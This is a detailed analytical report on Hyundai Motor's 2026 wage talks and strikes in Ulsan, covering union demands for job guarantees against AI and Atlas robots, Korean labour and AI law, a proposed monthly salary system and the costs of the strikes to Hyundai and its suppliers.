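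Hyundai challenged the ruling in court, 최 reported on 10 November, so the outcome is still open. Refusing to bargain in the meantime could be risky. A company must start talks once the national commission upholds its status as an employer, and failing to do so may count as an unfair labour practice, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea amended labour laws first 100 days see surge* (2026).

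The courts have not yet given Hyundai much guidance on the new law. On 21 May the Supreme Court ruled that the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which belongs to a separate group, had no duty to bargain with a subcontractor's union without an employment contract. But The Financial News' *Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the decision applied the old law. The labour ministry has supported a broader reading of the new law. Lee's *Labor Ministry* (2026) reported that on 22 June the ministry said a ruling for canteen workers at another shipbuilder, Hanwha Ocean, was consistent with its guidelines.

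Other companies face the same question. By 19 June, 1,161 subcontractor unions had demanded talks at 439 principal companies' workplaces, according to *노란봉투법 100일…원하청 교섭 본격화, 노사관계 새 시험대* (이, 2026). The government said the feared "tsunami" of bargaining had not arrived. The first agreement came only in September, at Hyundai Steel, another company in Hyundai Motor Group. It committed the company and four subsidiaries to improve their safety management, iNews24 reported. The agreement shows that the amended law can get a principal company to bargain, but a commitment on safety management falls far short of a union veto over the company's equipment.

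The Ulsan case could still matter for Atlas. Subcontractors' employees have done some of Hyundai's parts sequencing in Korea, so a robot might replace them before it replaces any union members. If Hyundai decides where the robots work and how people must behave around them, those employees would have a good argument that Hyundai controls their safety. They would have a harder time arguing that Hyundai must guarantee their jobs, because the subcontractor employs them and Hyundai can end the subcontract. The cooks, guards and cleaners in 최's list are less likely to work beside Atlas at first.

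### What the AI Basic Act requires

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day the union published its letter. Herald Economy reported that Hyundai cited the Act and the privacy law as sufficient protection during the pay talks. Neither law gives a union the right to approve a robot or requires a company to keep workers whom AI replaces.

The AI Basic Act mainly regulates companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI and label some AI-generated material. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which the law defines by listing uses that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies responsible for such AI must manage the risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain its results as far as technically possible.

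The list includes hiring but not ordinary assembly work. An AI system that evaluated job applicants could therefore be high-impact, while one that controlled Atlas as it sorted roof racks probably would not be. If Hyundai's managers decided to replace a worker with Atlas, the law would not regulate their decision just because Atlas runs on AI.

The Personal Information Protection Act is more useful to workers who share a factory with the robots. If recordings from Atlas's cameras identify employees, Hyundai needs a legal basis to collect the recordings and to train other robots on them. Employees can also ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, and in some cases refuse the decision. This could help a worker disciplined by software because of robot footage, but not one who lost a job because managers chose to buy the robot.

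## The demand for job guarantees in the 2026 talks

Hyundai Motor and the union opened the 2026 pay talks at the Ulsan plant on 6 May, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor union escalates strike action* (2026). In January the union had insisted that no robot enter the workplace without its agreement. In the talks it instead asked for a guarantee of jobs and working conditions. By early July the two sides were closer on AI than on pay, bonuses or retirement, but Hyundai had not given the guarantee.

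### What the union asked for on AI

The published demand for job guarantees is one line in a list. The Korean wording in 양 (2026), *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*, translates as "guarantee of employment and working conditions following the introduction of AI". English versions differ only slightly. Choi wrote of guarantees "related to" AI, and Kim (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union, wage negotiations break down*, of guarantees against the effects of technological changes such as AI. None of these versions includes a right to approve or refuse a technology.

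Reporters disagreed about what the union wanted. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, summarised the dispute as workers "demanding a veto over the robots", although the article itself mentioned only "a say" in how automation arrives. Lee reported that the union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions. 설 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 하계휴가 이후 협상 재개…8월 제시안이 임단협 분수령*, reported that the union asked for mandatory talks before Hyundai introduces AI or robots, and for a guarantee of jobs and conditions.

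In the pay talks, the union mainly asked for a job guarantee and probably wanted consultation as well. Stan's reading that it sought a veto is almost certainly wrong for these talks. That reading fits the January letter, and Stan may have carried it over from there. 설 used the Korean word for consultation, not the one for agreement, and the union spoke of joint discussions when the subject came up in the talks.

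The one-line demand does not specify what Hyundai would have to guarantee. It could mean that no current employee would lose a job because of AI. Hyundai could probably accept that, since it could still shrink the workforce by not replacing people who retire. Or it could mean that the number of jobs would not fall, which would remove much of the financial reason for buying robots. The union at Kia was clearer, asking for guarantees of "total employment" and for mandatory consultation whenever the company brings in new technology or machines, according to Financial News' *We Want 30% of Net Profit* (2026).

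The Hyundai demand also refers to AI rather than to Atlas or robots, so it is broader than the January letter in one respect. It would cover software that plans shifts or inspects welds.

The union did not publicly explain why it had dropped the condition from its letter. It probably dropped the condition because the collective agreement was not due for negotiation until 2027 and because a strike over job protection would carry less legal risk.

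### The other demands

The AI guarantee was one of about a dozen items. The table compares the main demands with the company's position on 8 July. Choi and Asia Economy reported the demands, and 양 and Financial News' *Hyundai Motor labor union to stage two-hour partial strikes daily* (2026) reported the company's position.

| Subject | The union's demand | The company's position by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
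| Base pay | 149,600 won more a month, on top of seniority raises | 89,000 won more |
| Performance bonus | 30% of 2025 net profit | 350% of monthly pay, 10 million won and 15 shares |
| Regular bonus | 800%, up from 750% | No increase offered |
| Retirement age | Up to 65, in line with the state pension | Only after social consensus and a change in the law |
| Dismissed members | Reinstatement | No agreement |
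| Hiring | Regular employees to replace those who leave | Flexible staffing |
| Pay system and working hours | A full monthly salary, and shorter hours without more intense work | A joint task force on both |
| AI | A guarantee of employment and working conditions | Joint work on job security and working conditions |

The performance bonus was by far the most expensive of the demands whose cost could be calculated. The union was asking for 30% of Hyundai's 2025 net profit of 10.36 trillion won, or 3.11 trillion won, to be shared with workers at subcontractors inside the plants. The rise in base pay would cost only about 71 billion won a year for the union's 39,668 members, although it would recur every year and increase other payments calculated from base pay.

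Business leaders argued that labour costs on this scale would disrupt the group's investment in AI and robotics. Financial News described the bonus as far higher than Hyundai's operating profit of 2.51 trillion won for the first quarter of 2026, but this compares a yearly payment with three months of profit. The bonus could leave Hyundai with less money for robots, as well as for other purchases. The AI demand was a separate matter, and its cost could not be estimated because nobody had defined what the guarantee would cover.

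It is hard to judge from the lists how much AI mattered to the union. Choi and Kim put it third, after base pay and the performance bonus. Asia Economy left AI out of its report on the day the delegates settled the demands, though it interpreted the monthly salary as protection against losing paid hours to robots.

Several demands that do not mention AI would also have limited how far robots could reduce the workforce. The most important concerned hiring. If Hyundai had to replace everyone who retired, it could not use robots to shrink the workforce gradually, which is how they are most likely to eliminate jobs in Ulsan. A firm promise on hiring might therefore have protected more jobs than a loosely worded promise about AI. By 7 July, hiring and retirement were the two hardest issues in the talks, according to 양.

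The union's demands for later retirement and new hiring partly conflict. If Hyundai needs a fixed number of workers, each person who stays on after 60 leaves one fewer vacancy for a new recruit. If robots reduced the number of workers needed, the conflict would get worse, and the union would have to choose between protecting jobs for its older members and securing jobs for people who had not yet joined.

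### The eighth round

AI was a main topic at the eighth round of talks, on 4 June. Herald Economy reported that the union called for joint discussions to prepare for the job insecurity that AI might cause. The union also said that Hyundai must not use AI "as a means to replace workers". The company answered that existing laws, including the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act, gave enough protection, and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment.

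The legal argument was weak, because neither law protects workers replaced by machines. The company had a better case that forecasts were premature. It had set no date for Atlas in Korea, and the robot's training center in Georgia was only beginning pilot operation that month. Without knowing how fast Atlas works or how often it fails, nobody could do more than guess how many people it would replace in Ulsan.

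Still, seventeen days before the eighth round, the group had told investors that it would put more than 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia plants. Boston Dynamics' estimate that most customers would recover their investment within two years must also have rested on some assumption about the labour saved. If the group knew enough to give investors a number of robots, it could have given the union a range of possible effects on jobs, or at least told it which kinds of work it was considering for the robots.

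By early July the company was also resisting the demand for new hiring, arguing that staffing had to stay flexible to allow for automation and higher productivity, 양 reported. This does not strictly contradict what it said in June, since a company that cannot predict its needs has good reason to keep its options open. But it means the company thought automation likely enough to reduce its need for workers that it did not want to commit to hiring them, which was close to what the union feared.

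Uncertainty is also a poor reason to refuse every kind of guarantee. A promise not to dismiss anyone because of AI would cost Hyundai almost nothing if AI has little effect on jobs, and workers will need it if the effect is large. Lee wrote that the demand was particularly difficult for management because it raised broader questions about restructuring the workforce and guaranteeing jobs over the long term. An open-ended promise could also leave Hyundai with higher labour costs than competitors that used robots freely. Hyundai could have reduced the risk by limiting the guarantee to current employees, for example, or by agreeing to negotiate one before setting a date for bringing Atlas to Korea.

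At the same session the union asked for regular pay-grade increases for retired workers whom Hyundai rehires on fixed-term contracts. The company refused, saying it had already improved their conditions. Critics of the rehiring scheme, which began in 2019, say expanding it could leave less room for new permanent employees. So the two sides were arguing over who should get retiring workers' jobs even without robots.

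### The breakdown and the strike vote

When the union broke off the talks on 12 June, one of its officials complained that the company kept repeating "like a parrot" that business was difficult, Kim reported. The union said Hyundai could afford to pay after a record-breaking performance. *Hyundai Motor, Kia, GM Korea on verge of strike* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's net profit fell by more than 20 percent in 2025, so the record cannot have been in profit.

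Members voted on a strike on 24 June. Some reports put support at 86 percent and others at 92 percent. Both figures are correct, but they are percentages of different groups. *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026) gives the counts.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Union members | 39,668 |
| Members who voted | 37,348 |
| Votes for a strike | 34,371 |

The votes in favour came to 86.65 percent of all members and 92.03 percent of those who voted. Stan wrongly reported that 92 percent of the union's 39,668 members had backed a strike, which would have required about 36,500 votes in favour, some 2,100 more than the union received. Legally, the share of all members counts, and the union passed the threshold of half the membership by more than 14,500 votes.

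The ballot was about industrial action after the 2026 bargaining as a whole broke down, so it is much weaker evidence of members' views on robots than some headlines implied. A member could vote yes for the bonus or the later retirement age without caring about Atlas, and nobody asked the members whether they would strike over AI alone. Lee's headline said the union was preparing to use a strike "against Atlas robot deployment", and Stan's said workers had voted to strike "over robot fears".

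On 25 June the National Labor Relations Commission suspended its mediation, which cleared the way for a legal strike. It proposed no settlement, so it offered no view on what protection against AI would be reasonable.

### A job deal outside the pay talks

When the union broke off the talks, it kept one other channel open, the joint Employment Stability Committee. The committee met on the day of the strike vote and again the next day, and on 26 June the two sides agreed on how to treat workers during the rebuilding of Ulsan's Plant 1 and Line 42. The deal was far more specific than anything said about AI. Workers born from 1966 to 1968, who are close to retirement, get the highest priority for transfers, 헤럴드경제 reported. Hyundai also waived some of its usual conditions, such as two years' service in the current department.

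The two sides could be this precise because they knew which lines would close and that demolition would start in September 2027. They had no such facts about Atlas in Korea. They could reach a similar agreement for workers displaced by robots once Hyundai named the stations where it wanted to use the robots.

Even so, priority for a job is weaker than a guarantee, since the number of workers who can return depends on how many the rebuilt plant needs. Some union members worried that the plant's greater automation would eventually mean fewer workers, forced transfers or more intense work. Others objected that the leadership had hurried the deal through without consulting them. One union official compared the deal unfavourably with an agreement for a new Kia factory, which guaranteed up to two years of paid leave.

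### The offers of early July

On 29 June Choi Young-il, Hyundai's chief executive, visited the union's office and asked it to return to the talks. Lee Jong-cheol, the head of the union, replied that members deserved a fair share of the results of their work. The two sides met again on 2 July, and the company made its first full pay offer, which included a monthly raise of 79,000 won, a bonus of 350 percent plus 9 million won, and 10 shares. Four days later it added smaller items, including an in-house qualification for technical jobs and better allowances for work in heat or with harmful substances.

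Yang reported that by 7 July the union and Hyundai had partly agreed on a joint response to new technologies such as AI and batteries, and on consulting each other about new businesses and how to staff them. The next day, Financial News reported that they would work on job security during the industry's transformation and on improving members' working conditions when Hyundai introduces AI.

The fifteenth round, on 8 July, failed over pay rather than job guarantees. The company raised its offer to the figures in the table, and the union rejected it. Every part of the offer was still below the 2025 settlement, which had included twice as many shares. The company cited a fall of about 19.5 percent in its 2025 operating profit and weak sales in 2026, while the union wanted pay to keep up with inflation. Financial News named the pay rise and the regular bonus as the biggest issues. That evening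 the union decided on partial strikes from 13 July but said it would keep negotiating.

Lee still reported on 10 July that AI was holding up the talks, quoting an unnamed industry official who said the demand had made an early settlement harder. The reports of common ground are more convincing because they name specific points of agreement. But both accounts could be partly right, since Hyundai had agreed to work with the union on job security but had not promised that anyone would keep a job.

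## The proposal to replace hourly pay with a monthly salary

Robots could lower the income of Hyundai's workers even if nobody lost a job. Part of a production worker's pay depends on overtime, night and weekend work, so workers earn less when fewer of those hours are available. The union therefore asked for a full monthly salary system, in which pay does not change with the hours worked. On 8 July 2026 Hyundai agreed to study the idea but did not commit to adopting it.

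### How Hyundai pays its production workers

Hyundai moved its production workers to monthly salaries in 2012, according to Lee's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026), but it still pays overtime and night allowances by the hours worked. Workers therefore get a fairly steady base wage plus additions that vary from month to month, which Asia Economy called an hourly wage converted to monthly pay. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) is thus only partly right in describing the proposal as a change from an hourly system that had lasted nearly 60 years.

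Workers earn extra pay for overtime, night shifts and special duty, which at a car plant mostly means weekend and holiday shifts. Korean law requires employers to pay at least 50 percent extra for overtime, work between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and work on holidays. Hyundai's late shift starts at 3:30 p.m. and ends after midnight, so everyone on it earns some night pay. Workers also receive a regular bonus and a performance bonus.

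Hyundai can reduce extra pay more easily than the base wage, because it can schedule fewer weekend shifts without shortening the normal working week. It also has more reason to use robots for these shifts, because workers cost at least 50% more on holidays and robots don't.

Robots could reduce workers' pay even if people still worked alongside them on weekend shifts. If robots took over a third of the stations on a line, a weekend shift would need a third fewer people. Workers who shared the remaining places equally would each lose a third of their weekend pay.

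None of this has happened in Ulsan yet, despite the Financial News headline. Workers would lose the same pay if weak sales or a shift of Hyundai's production to Georgia eliminated the hours.

### What the two sides agreed on 8 July

The union had demanded the full monthly salary since April. It wanted to protect incomes if automation reduced working hours, according to BusinessToday's *Hyundai Motor Workers Strike Over Bonuses, Robot Job Security* (2026).

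On 8 July, the day the union rejected the company's improved pay offer, the two sides agreed on a research project about the monthly salary system. A joint task force would then use the results to discuss when and how to introduce the system. Financial News expected the task force to consult outside advisers and look at how foreign carmakers pay their workers.

Some reports treated this as an agreement to introduce the salary, but Hyundai denied on 13 July that there was such an agreement. A company official later told Lee that it "should not be interpreted as a decision to adopt the system". The plan to discuss "timing and method" makes adoption sound likely, but both sides could still prefer a smaller change after the research, such as raising the base wage and keeping some overtime pay.

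Edaily's *현대차 노사, 완전월급제 도입 윤관…노사 공동 TFT서 세부안 논의* (2026) reported that Hyundai Motor and its union would negotiate a final plan in their 2027 collective bargaining. Those talks would take place before Atlas is due to start work in Georgia.

### What a cut in overtime would cost a worker

The following example shows how much of a worker's income is at risk. The bonus rate comes from press reports, and the other figures are assumptions.

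| Part of monthly pay | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base wage | 3,135,000 won | Assumption: 15,000 won an hour for 209 paid hours, the usual Korean monthly figure, which includes paid rest days |
| Regular bonus, spread over the year | 1,959,000 won | Reported rate of 750% a year, applied to the base wage |
| Night additions | 150,000 won | Assumption: ten late shifts a month, each with two hours of night work at 50% extra |
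| Weekend work | 540,000 won | Assumption: three eight-hour shifts a month at one and a half times the hourly wage |
| Total | 5,784,000 won | |

These assumptions give a realistic yearly income of about 99 million won, including the performance bonus from the 2025 settlement but not the shares. That is close to the 100 million won the union used in January.

The next table compares the current system with a fixed salary equal to the worker's previous average pay.

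| Change in work | Monthly pay under the current system | Loss | Monthly pay under a fixed salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,784,000 won | None | 5,784,000 won |
| One weekend shift fewer | 5,604,000 won | 3% | 5,784,000 won |
| No weekend shifts | 5,244,000 won | 9% | 5,784,000 won |
| No weekend shifts and no late shifts | 5,094,000 won | 12% | 5,784,000 won |

The worker would keep most of the income even in the last case, because the base wage and regular bonus do not depend on extra hours. But losing 9 percent of monthly pay would cost the worker about 6.5 million won a year. To make up for it, the union would have to win an increase of more than 300,000 won a month in the base wage and its bonus.

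The example may understate the loss. In December 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that regular bonuses like Hyundai's count towards the ordinary wage employers use to calculate overtime pay. If Hyundai includes the whole bonus, each extra hour is worth about 60 percent more than in the table.

Workers about to retire could lose more, because lower pay in their last three months also reduces their severance pay, as happens after a strike. For someone with 22 years' service, earning 540,000 won less in each of those months would reduce severance pay by about 12 million won. A fixed salary would prevent this reduction.

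### What workers and the company would gain

A monthly salary would give workers a steady income, and they could more easily accept shorter hours because working less would not reduce their pay. The union already wants shorter hours and demanded a shorter week in 2025. Under the current system, many members want more free time but also need the extra pay from weekend shifts.

A monthly salary could also help Hyundai introduce robots. Workers who expect a robot to take away their weekend shifts have a reason to oppose it, but they might welcome it if they got those weekends off at full pay. Hyundai could then negotiate with the union about robots without having to negotiate compensation for lost overtime each time.

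In return, the company would take on a fixed cost. If the worker in the example stopped doing weekend shifts, Hyundai would save 540,000 won a month under the current system and nothing under the fixed salary. For every 10,000 such workers, the difference would be about 65 billion won a year. Robots would save Hyundai that much less, at least until the workforce shrank.

The proposal could therefore hurt the union by giving Hyundai more reason to cut jobs. Suppose 100 workers each do 160 regular hours and 24 weekend hours a month, and robots make all the weekend hours unnecessary. Hyundai could keep all 100 on shorter hours, or let 13 retire without replacing them and have the other 87 work as much as before. Compared with shortening everyone's hours, the smaller workforce would save Hyundai about 21 million won a month in pay under the current system and 75 million won under a fixed salary.

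A fixed monthly salary would protect employees' incomes but give Hyundai a stronger reason to let the number of jobs fall. To protect both jobs and incomes, the union would also need a firm promise on hiring.

### Where to set the salary

The two sides would first have to decide how much overtime pay to include in the salary. Workers would want to base it on a year with plenty of weekend work, while the company would prefer a year with little. The year 2026 would be a poor choice because of the strikes and the union's refusal to work weekend overtime during the dispute, as Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026) reported.

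A single amount for everyone would also leave some union members worse off. People who build popular cars may get more weekend work than people on other lines. If the salary included pay for three weekend shifts, someone who usually worked five would lose 360,000 won a month, while someone who usually worked one would gain as much. Basing each person's salary on past overtime would avoid these losses, but it would make pay differences permanent even though they may have come from only a few years of strong sales for one model.

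The regular bonus complicates the calculation further, because it is a percentage of the ordinary wage. If Hyundai moved the 690,000 won of night and weekend pay in the example into the wage used for the bonus, the bonus would rise by about 5.2 million won a year, giving the worker a raise of about 5 percent for the same work. To avoid this, the two sides could lower the bonus percentage or exclude the added money from the bonus calculation, but workers might see either change as a loss.

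### Extra hours and falling output

Car production rises and falls with demand, and carmakers use overtime and weekend shifts to keep up. Kim Pil-soo, a professor of automotive technology at Daelim University, told Lee that putting overtime pay into fixed salaries would take away much of this flexibility.

How much Hyundai would lose depends on what the salary covers. If it included 24 weekend hours a month, the company could schedule up to that many at no further cost, but it would pay for them even in months when it didn't need them. It would still have to pay extra for anything above 24 hours, because under Korean law an employer that can measure working hours cannot use a fixed salary to avoid the overtime premium.

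The union would also have to accept some obligation to work the hours the salary covers. Its members can refuse weekend shifts to put pressure on the company, but they lose the pay for those shifts. Hyundai is unlikely to pay for weekend work in advance if the union can still refuse it.

One possible compromise is the working-time account, which German carmakers commonly use. Workers receive steady pay, build up a debt of hours when demand is weak and work it off when demand recovers. This works well for ordinary ups and downs in sales but badly for hours that robots take over permanently, because the busy period needed to repay the debt might never come. The two sides would then have to decide whether to write off the hours, and doing so would amount to a permanently shorter working week.

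Workers paid by the hour would also lose income if Hyundai moved production abroad. A salary that stayed the same whatever the reason for the lost hours would protect Ulsan workers' pay both from robots and from a move of production to America. Hyundai might accept this for robots, which at least save it some labour, but ask for an exception when sales collapse.

Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering at Daeduk University, raised a different concern, that workers might lose motivation if they no longer saw a link between pay and performance. This is less convincing for an assembly line, where the speed of the line largely determines how much each person does. Overtime pay also depends on hours rather than output, so workers earn more if their line falls behind and has to run on a Saturday than if they finish during the week.

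He was more convincing about the need for a fair way to measure work. If robots did half the tasks at a station, the number of cars leaving it would no longer be a good measure of the work people did there. Hwang Yong-yeon, who heads labour policy at the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, wanted the discussion to focus on how both sides could raise productivity. But some of the higher output would come from the robots, so the two sides would still have to agree on the workers' share of the gain.

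Business groups also worry about the effect on other companies. Yoo Il-ho of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry expected workers at small and medium-sized manufacturers to make similar demands if Hyundai adopted monthly salaries. Many of these firms would find it harder than Hyundai to pay for idle hours, especially suppliers whose orders depend on Hyundai's production.

### Earlier reforms and the next step

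Hyundai's 2012 move to monthly salaries was part of a wider change that ended overnight work the next year. Workers kept their pay while working shorter shifts, and in return the union accepted faster assembly lines. Robots could make a similar exchange easier, since they might raise output without making people work faster.

A later attempt to reform pay was less successful. In July 2022 the company and the union agreed to revise the seniority-based pay scale, under which wages rise with years of service. A task force had until the end of March 2023 to draw up a plan, according to Choi's *Hyundai Motor to Overhaul Wage System Significantly*. A separate body was to consider pay for researchers, whom Hyundai was struggling to recruit. A company official said at the time that nothing specific had been decided. In the 2025 settlement the two sides set up another joint task force on working hours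 and the wage system, which suggests the earlier one had left important questions open.

The August 2026 settlement did not introduce the full monthly salary either. *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026) does not list it among the main terms. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two sides promised to cooperate on improving labour systems and productivity. That could include the pay system, but the promise is vaguer than the July agreement and adds no deadline.

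Any change would therefore still come through the research and the joint task force, and could first be adopted in the 2027 contract talks. It makes sense to negotiate the salary together with the regular bonus, also due for discussion then, because a higher bonus percentage would make it more expensive for Hyundai to move overtime pay into the base wage.

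## The strikes of July and August 2026

Hyundai Motor's union struck on fifteen days between 13 July and 21 August 2026, at first for two hours a shift and finally for a whole day. It mainly wanted a better offer on pay, bonuses and retirement. It also demanded protection against AI, and many foreign reports presented the stoppages as the car industry's first strike over humanoid robots.

### From two hours to a full day

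On the evening of 8 July, after rejecting the company's pay offer, the union scheduled its first three strike days for 13 to 15 July. On 13 July the morning shift stopped work at 1:30 p.m. and the afternoon shift at 10:10 p.m., each two hours early, according to *현대차 노조, 오늘부터 3일간 2시간씩 부분파업 돌입* (설, 2026). This first stoppage ended on 15 July, although *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) gives that date as the start.

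Korean reports give the following dates and hours.

| Strike days | Hours per shift each day | Running total per member | Running total for the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 July | 2 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 20–22 July | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| 29–31 July | 4 | 30 | 60 |
| 12–13 August | 4 | 38 | 76 |
| 14 August | 6 | 44 | 88 |
| 19–20 August | 4 | 52 | 104 |
| 21 August | 8 | 60 | 120 |

The union had also planned a six-hour strike for 18 August. 황 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 10년 만 전면 파업···임단협 갈등 최고조*, reported that it took place but counted only 44 hours of strikes by the next morning, too few to include it. The two sides held talks in Ulsan on 18 August, so the union probably called the strike off.

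The final total of 60 hours also leaves no room for the four-hour strikes planned for 24 and 25 August. *Hyundai union back in wage talks after rare full-day strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on 24 August that the two sides were talking again. They reached a tentative agreement early the next morning.

Choi Young-il, who heads Hyundai's production in Korea, took a hard line from the start. He said past strikes had yielded "nothing but irreversible production losses, lost wages and harsh criticism" and that Hyundai would not make up the strikers' lost pay, according to Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won’t Strike, So Hyundai’s Workers Did It First*, which drew on a Bloomberg report.

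*현대차 노조, 20일부터 사흘간 2차 부분파업...매일 4시간씩* (설, 2026) reports that the union doubled the stoppages to four hours per shift on 20 July because management had not improved its offer. The morning shift now stopped at 10:50 a.m. and the afternoon shift at 7:30 p.m., each 4 hours and 40 minutes before the end of the shift. The extra 40 minutes were presumably a meal break that fell during the strike.

After a third set of strikes at the end of July, the plants closed for the summer holiday from 3 to 7 August. 설 reported that the union called for a better offer after the break and said that backing down would make its members' sacrifices meaningless. No better offer came, and on 11 August the union announced four more days of strikes.

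### An offer that stood still for six weeks

Hyundai raised its pay offer within a week in early July, before the strikes began, then left it unchanged until the final round of talks in late August. Meanwhile, Kia made its own union a better offer.

| | Hyundai, 2 July | Hyundai, 8 July | Kia, 18 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly base pay | 79,000 won | 89,000 won | 95,000 won |
| Bonus | 350% of monthly pay and 9 million won | 350% and 10 million won | 350% and 11.5 million won |
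| Company shares | 10 | 15 | 45 |

The numbers of shares are not directly comparable, because each company offered its own stock and the prices differ. But Kia also offered more base pay and cash, and its union had not yet gone on strike.

On 18 August Hyundai and its union met for the sixteenth round of talks, their first formal session in 41 days. *자동차·철강 '파업 전운'…현대차 10년 만에 전면파업, 포스코는 58년 만에 깨지나* (최, 2026) reports that the company brought no new offer on pay or bonuses. The company argued that the regular bonus, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed members did not belong in that year's wage talks. This argument had some merit for the regular bonus, since the union had tried to raise it through the collective agreement in 2025.

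Lee Jong-cheol, the union's head, replied that he would hold another session only once lower-level talks had produced a better proposal. Choi urged a quick settlement, citing the strikers' lost wages and the survival of parts makers. Choi also reported concern that if Kia's union settled first, Hyundai's members would grow angrier, because they were losing pay through strikes and had a worse offer. Kia had usually waited to see what Hyundai agreed.

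After twelve days of strikes, Hyundai still had not improved its offer. It did so only at the seventeenth round of talks, after the full-day strike, when the two sides agreed on 100,000 won more in monthly base pay and a larger bonus. The timing suggests that the full-day strike helped, but the company may also have wanted to settle before the Korean harvest holiday in September, a common target in these talks.

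### The full-day strike and the rally in Seoul

On 21 August, about 39,000 members were on strike and the lines stopped for 16 hours (황, 2026, *양재동서 피켓 치켜든 3000명에 도로 마비...현대차 노사 갈등 '최고조'*). It was the union's first full-day strike since 2016 (허, 2026, *현대차 노조, 상여금 50% 인상 등으로 10년 만에 하루 전면 파업 진행*).

The Carscoops headline *Hyundai Workers Go On Strike For The First Time In A Decade* is wrong, because the union had held partial strikes in September 2025 and again since July 2026. The article itself described the August action as the first "full strike" and mentioned the earlier walkouts.

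The article also described Kia's employees as being on strike. Members of Kia's union travelled to Seoul for the rally, but the union decided only that day to begin partial strikes on 26 August, according to 최 (2026), in *정년은 늘리고, 납품단가는 올려라"⋯현대차 본사앞 3000명 모였다[현장]*.

The Korean Metal Workers' Union, the Hyundai branch's parent federation, organised the rally as part of a joint strike across the car industry. About 3,000 people gathered outside the group's headquarters and blocked part of the road. The federation wanted Hyundai to stop pressing suppliers for lower prices, to bargain with subcontractors' workers, and to raise the retirement age throughout the group. It threatened a general strike on 26 August if the companies did not meet its demands.

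Some of these demands went well beyond the Hyundai branch's pay dispute. The crowd also chanted for job guarantees, but the federation did not mention robots in its main demands.

### What the strikes cost Hyundai

The strikes stopped the production lines for 120 hours, or seven and a half normal two-shift working days. Industry estimates put the loss at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026).

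The estimate of lost sales appears to come from multiplying an hourly loss by the number of hours the lines stopped. On the first day of the strikes, 설 put the loss at 18.7 billion won per hour. At that rate, the loss is 2.24 trillion won for 120 hours and about 224 billion won for the 12 hours lost over the first three strike days. The three-day figure fits the Wall Street Journal's early estimate of more than 200 billion won and around 5,000 vehicles, which humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Atlas strike puts humanoid deployment into labor talks* relayed.

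On 12 August, *현대차 생산 차질 4만여대···노조 추가 파업 단행* (권, 2026) reported a cumulative loss of 42,510 vehicles and more than 1.8 trillion won, although the July strikes had stopped the lines for only 60 hours. The figures probably included the strikes planned up to 18 August, which would have brought the total to 100 hours and 1.87 trillion won.

A day later, *현대차 노조, 휴가 끝나자 '4일 파업'···하반기 신차·실적 비상* (황, 2026) attributed losses of that size to July alone. This was almost certainly a mistake, because the August strikes would then have raised the final total to about 70,000 vehicles.

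One press report put the lost sales at just over 1 trillion won. The reporter may have counted the 60 hours each member was on strike instead of the hours the lines stopped, since 60 hours at 18.7 billion won an hour is 1.12 trillion. The figure would also be correct if it covered only the July strikes.

Hyundai's lost sales were much larger than its lost profit, because it did not have to pay striking workers or buy parts for cars it did not build. In the first quarter of 2026, the company's operating profit was about 5.5 percent of its sales. At that margin, 2.3 trillion won in sales would have produced about 126 billion won in operating profit. The actual loss was probably higher, because a plant's fixed costs continue when its lines stop.

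After the settlement, Hyundai planned to clear the backlog and speed up production of new models, including the Avante and a hybrid Genesis GV80, Herald Economy reported. But catching up may require overtime and weekend shifts at higher pay.

### What they cost suppliers

About 5,500 companies make parts for Hyundai or work inside its plants, 설 reported, citing figures the company gave the National Assembly. They include 124 subcontractors in the plants, 386 direct parts suppliers and about 5,000 smaller firms that supply those suppliers. When the lines stop, these companies cannot deliver their parts and have to wait longer for payment.

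Kim Pil-soo, the professor of automotive technology, estimated that a four-hour strike costs Hyundai 100 to 200 billion won in output. He put the total loss, including suppliers and transport, at three or four times that amount or more. That multiple is probably too high if it adds the suppliers' lost sales to Hyundai's, because the price of a car already includes the cost of its parts.

Kim was more convincing about the danger to individual companies. Small suppliers often have little room to adjust their production. He warned that a long dispute could cut their profit margins to 1 or 2 percent or push them into losses. Bankruptcies could then start among the smallest firms and spread up the supply chain. Even if Hyundai later orders all the parts it didn't buy during the strike, a supplier can run out of cash before the money arrives.

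Someone at a parts supplier told 설 that its workers earned about a third as much as Hyundai's union members and had to take unpaid days off during the strikes. A fire at another parts company had already interrupted their work. Like the strikers, they lost wages, but they would not receive the pay rise the union was seeking.

Some stoppages at suppliers were strikes by the suppliers' own workers. On 20 August, workers went on strike at parts makers in several regions, at some Hyundai Mobis plants and at Hyundai Glovis logistics sites in Ulsan. Their federation accused Hyundai of forcing down the prices it pays suppliers. Low prices leave a supplier with less money to survive a strike.

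### Was it a strike over humanoid robots?

The Wall Street Journal called the July action "the car industry's first factory stoppage addressing humanoid robots". Ars Technica's *Fear of humanoid robots spurs human workers to strike* (2026) quoted this line and also reported that the talks had broken down over the plan to deploy the robots.

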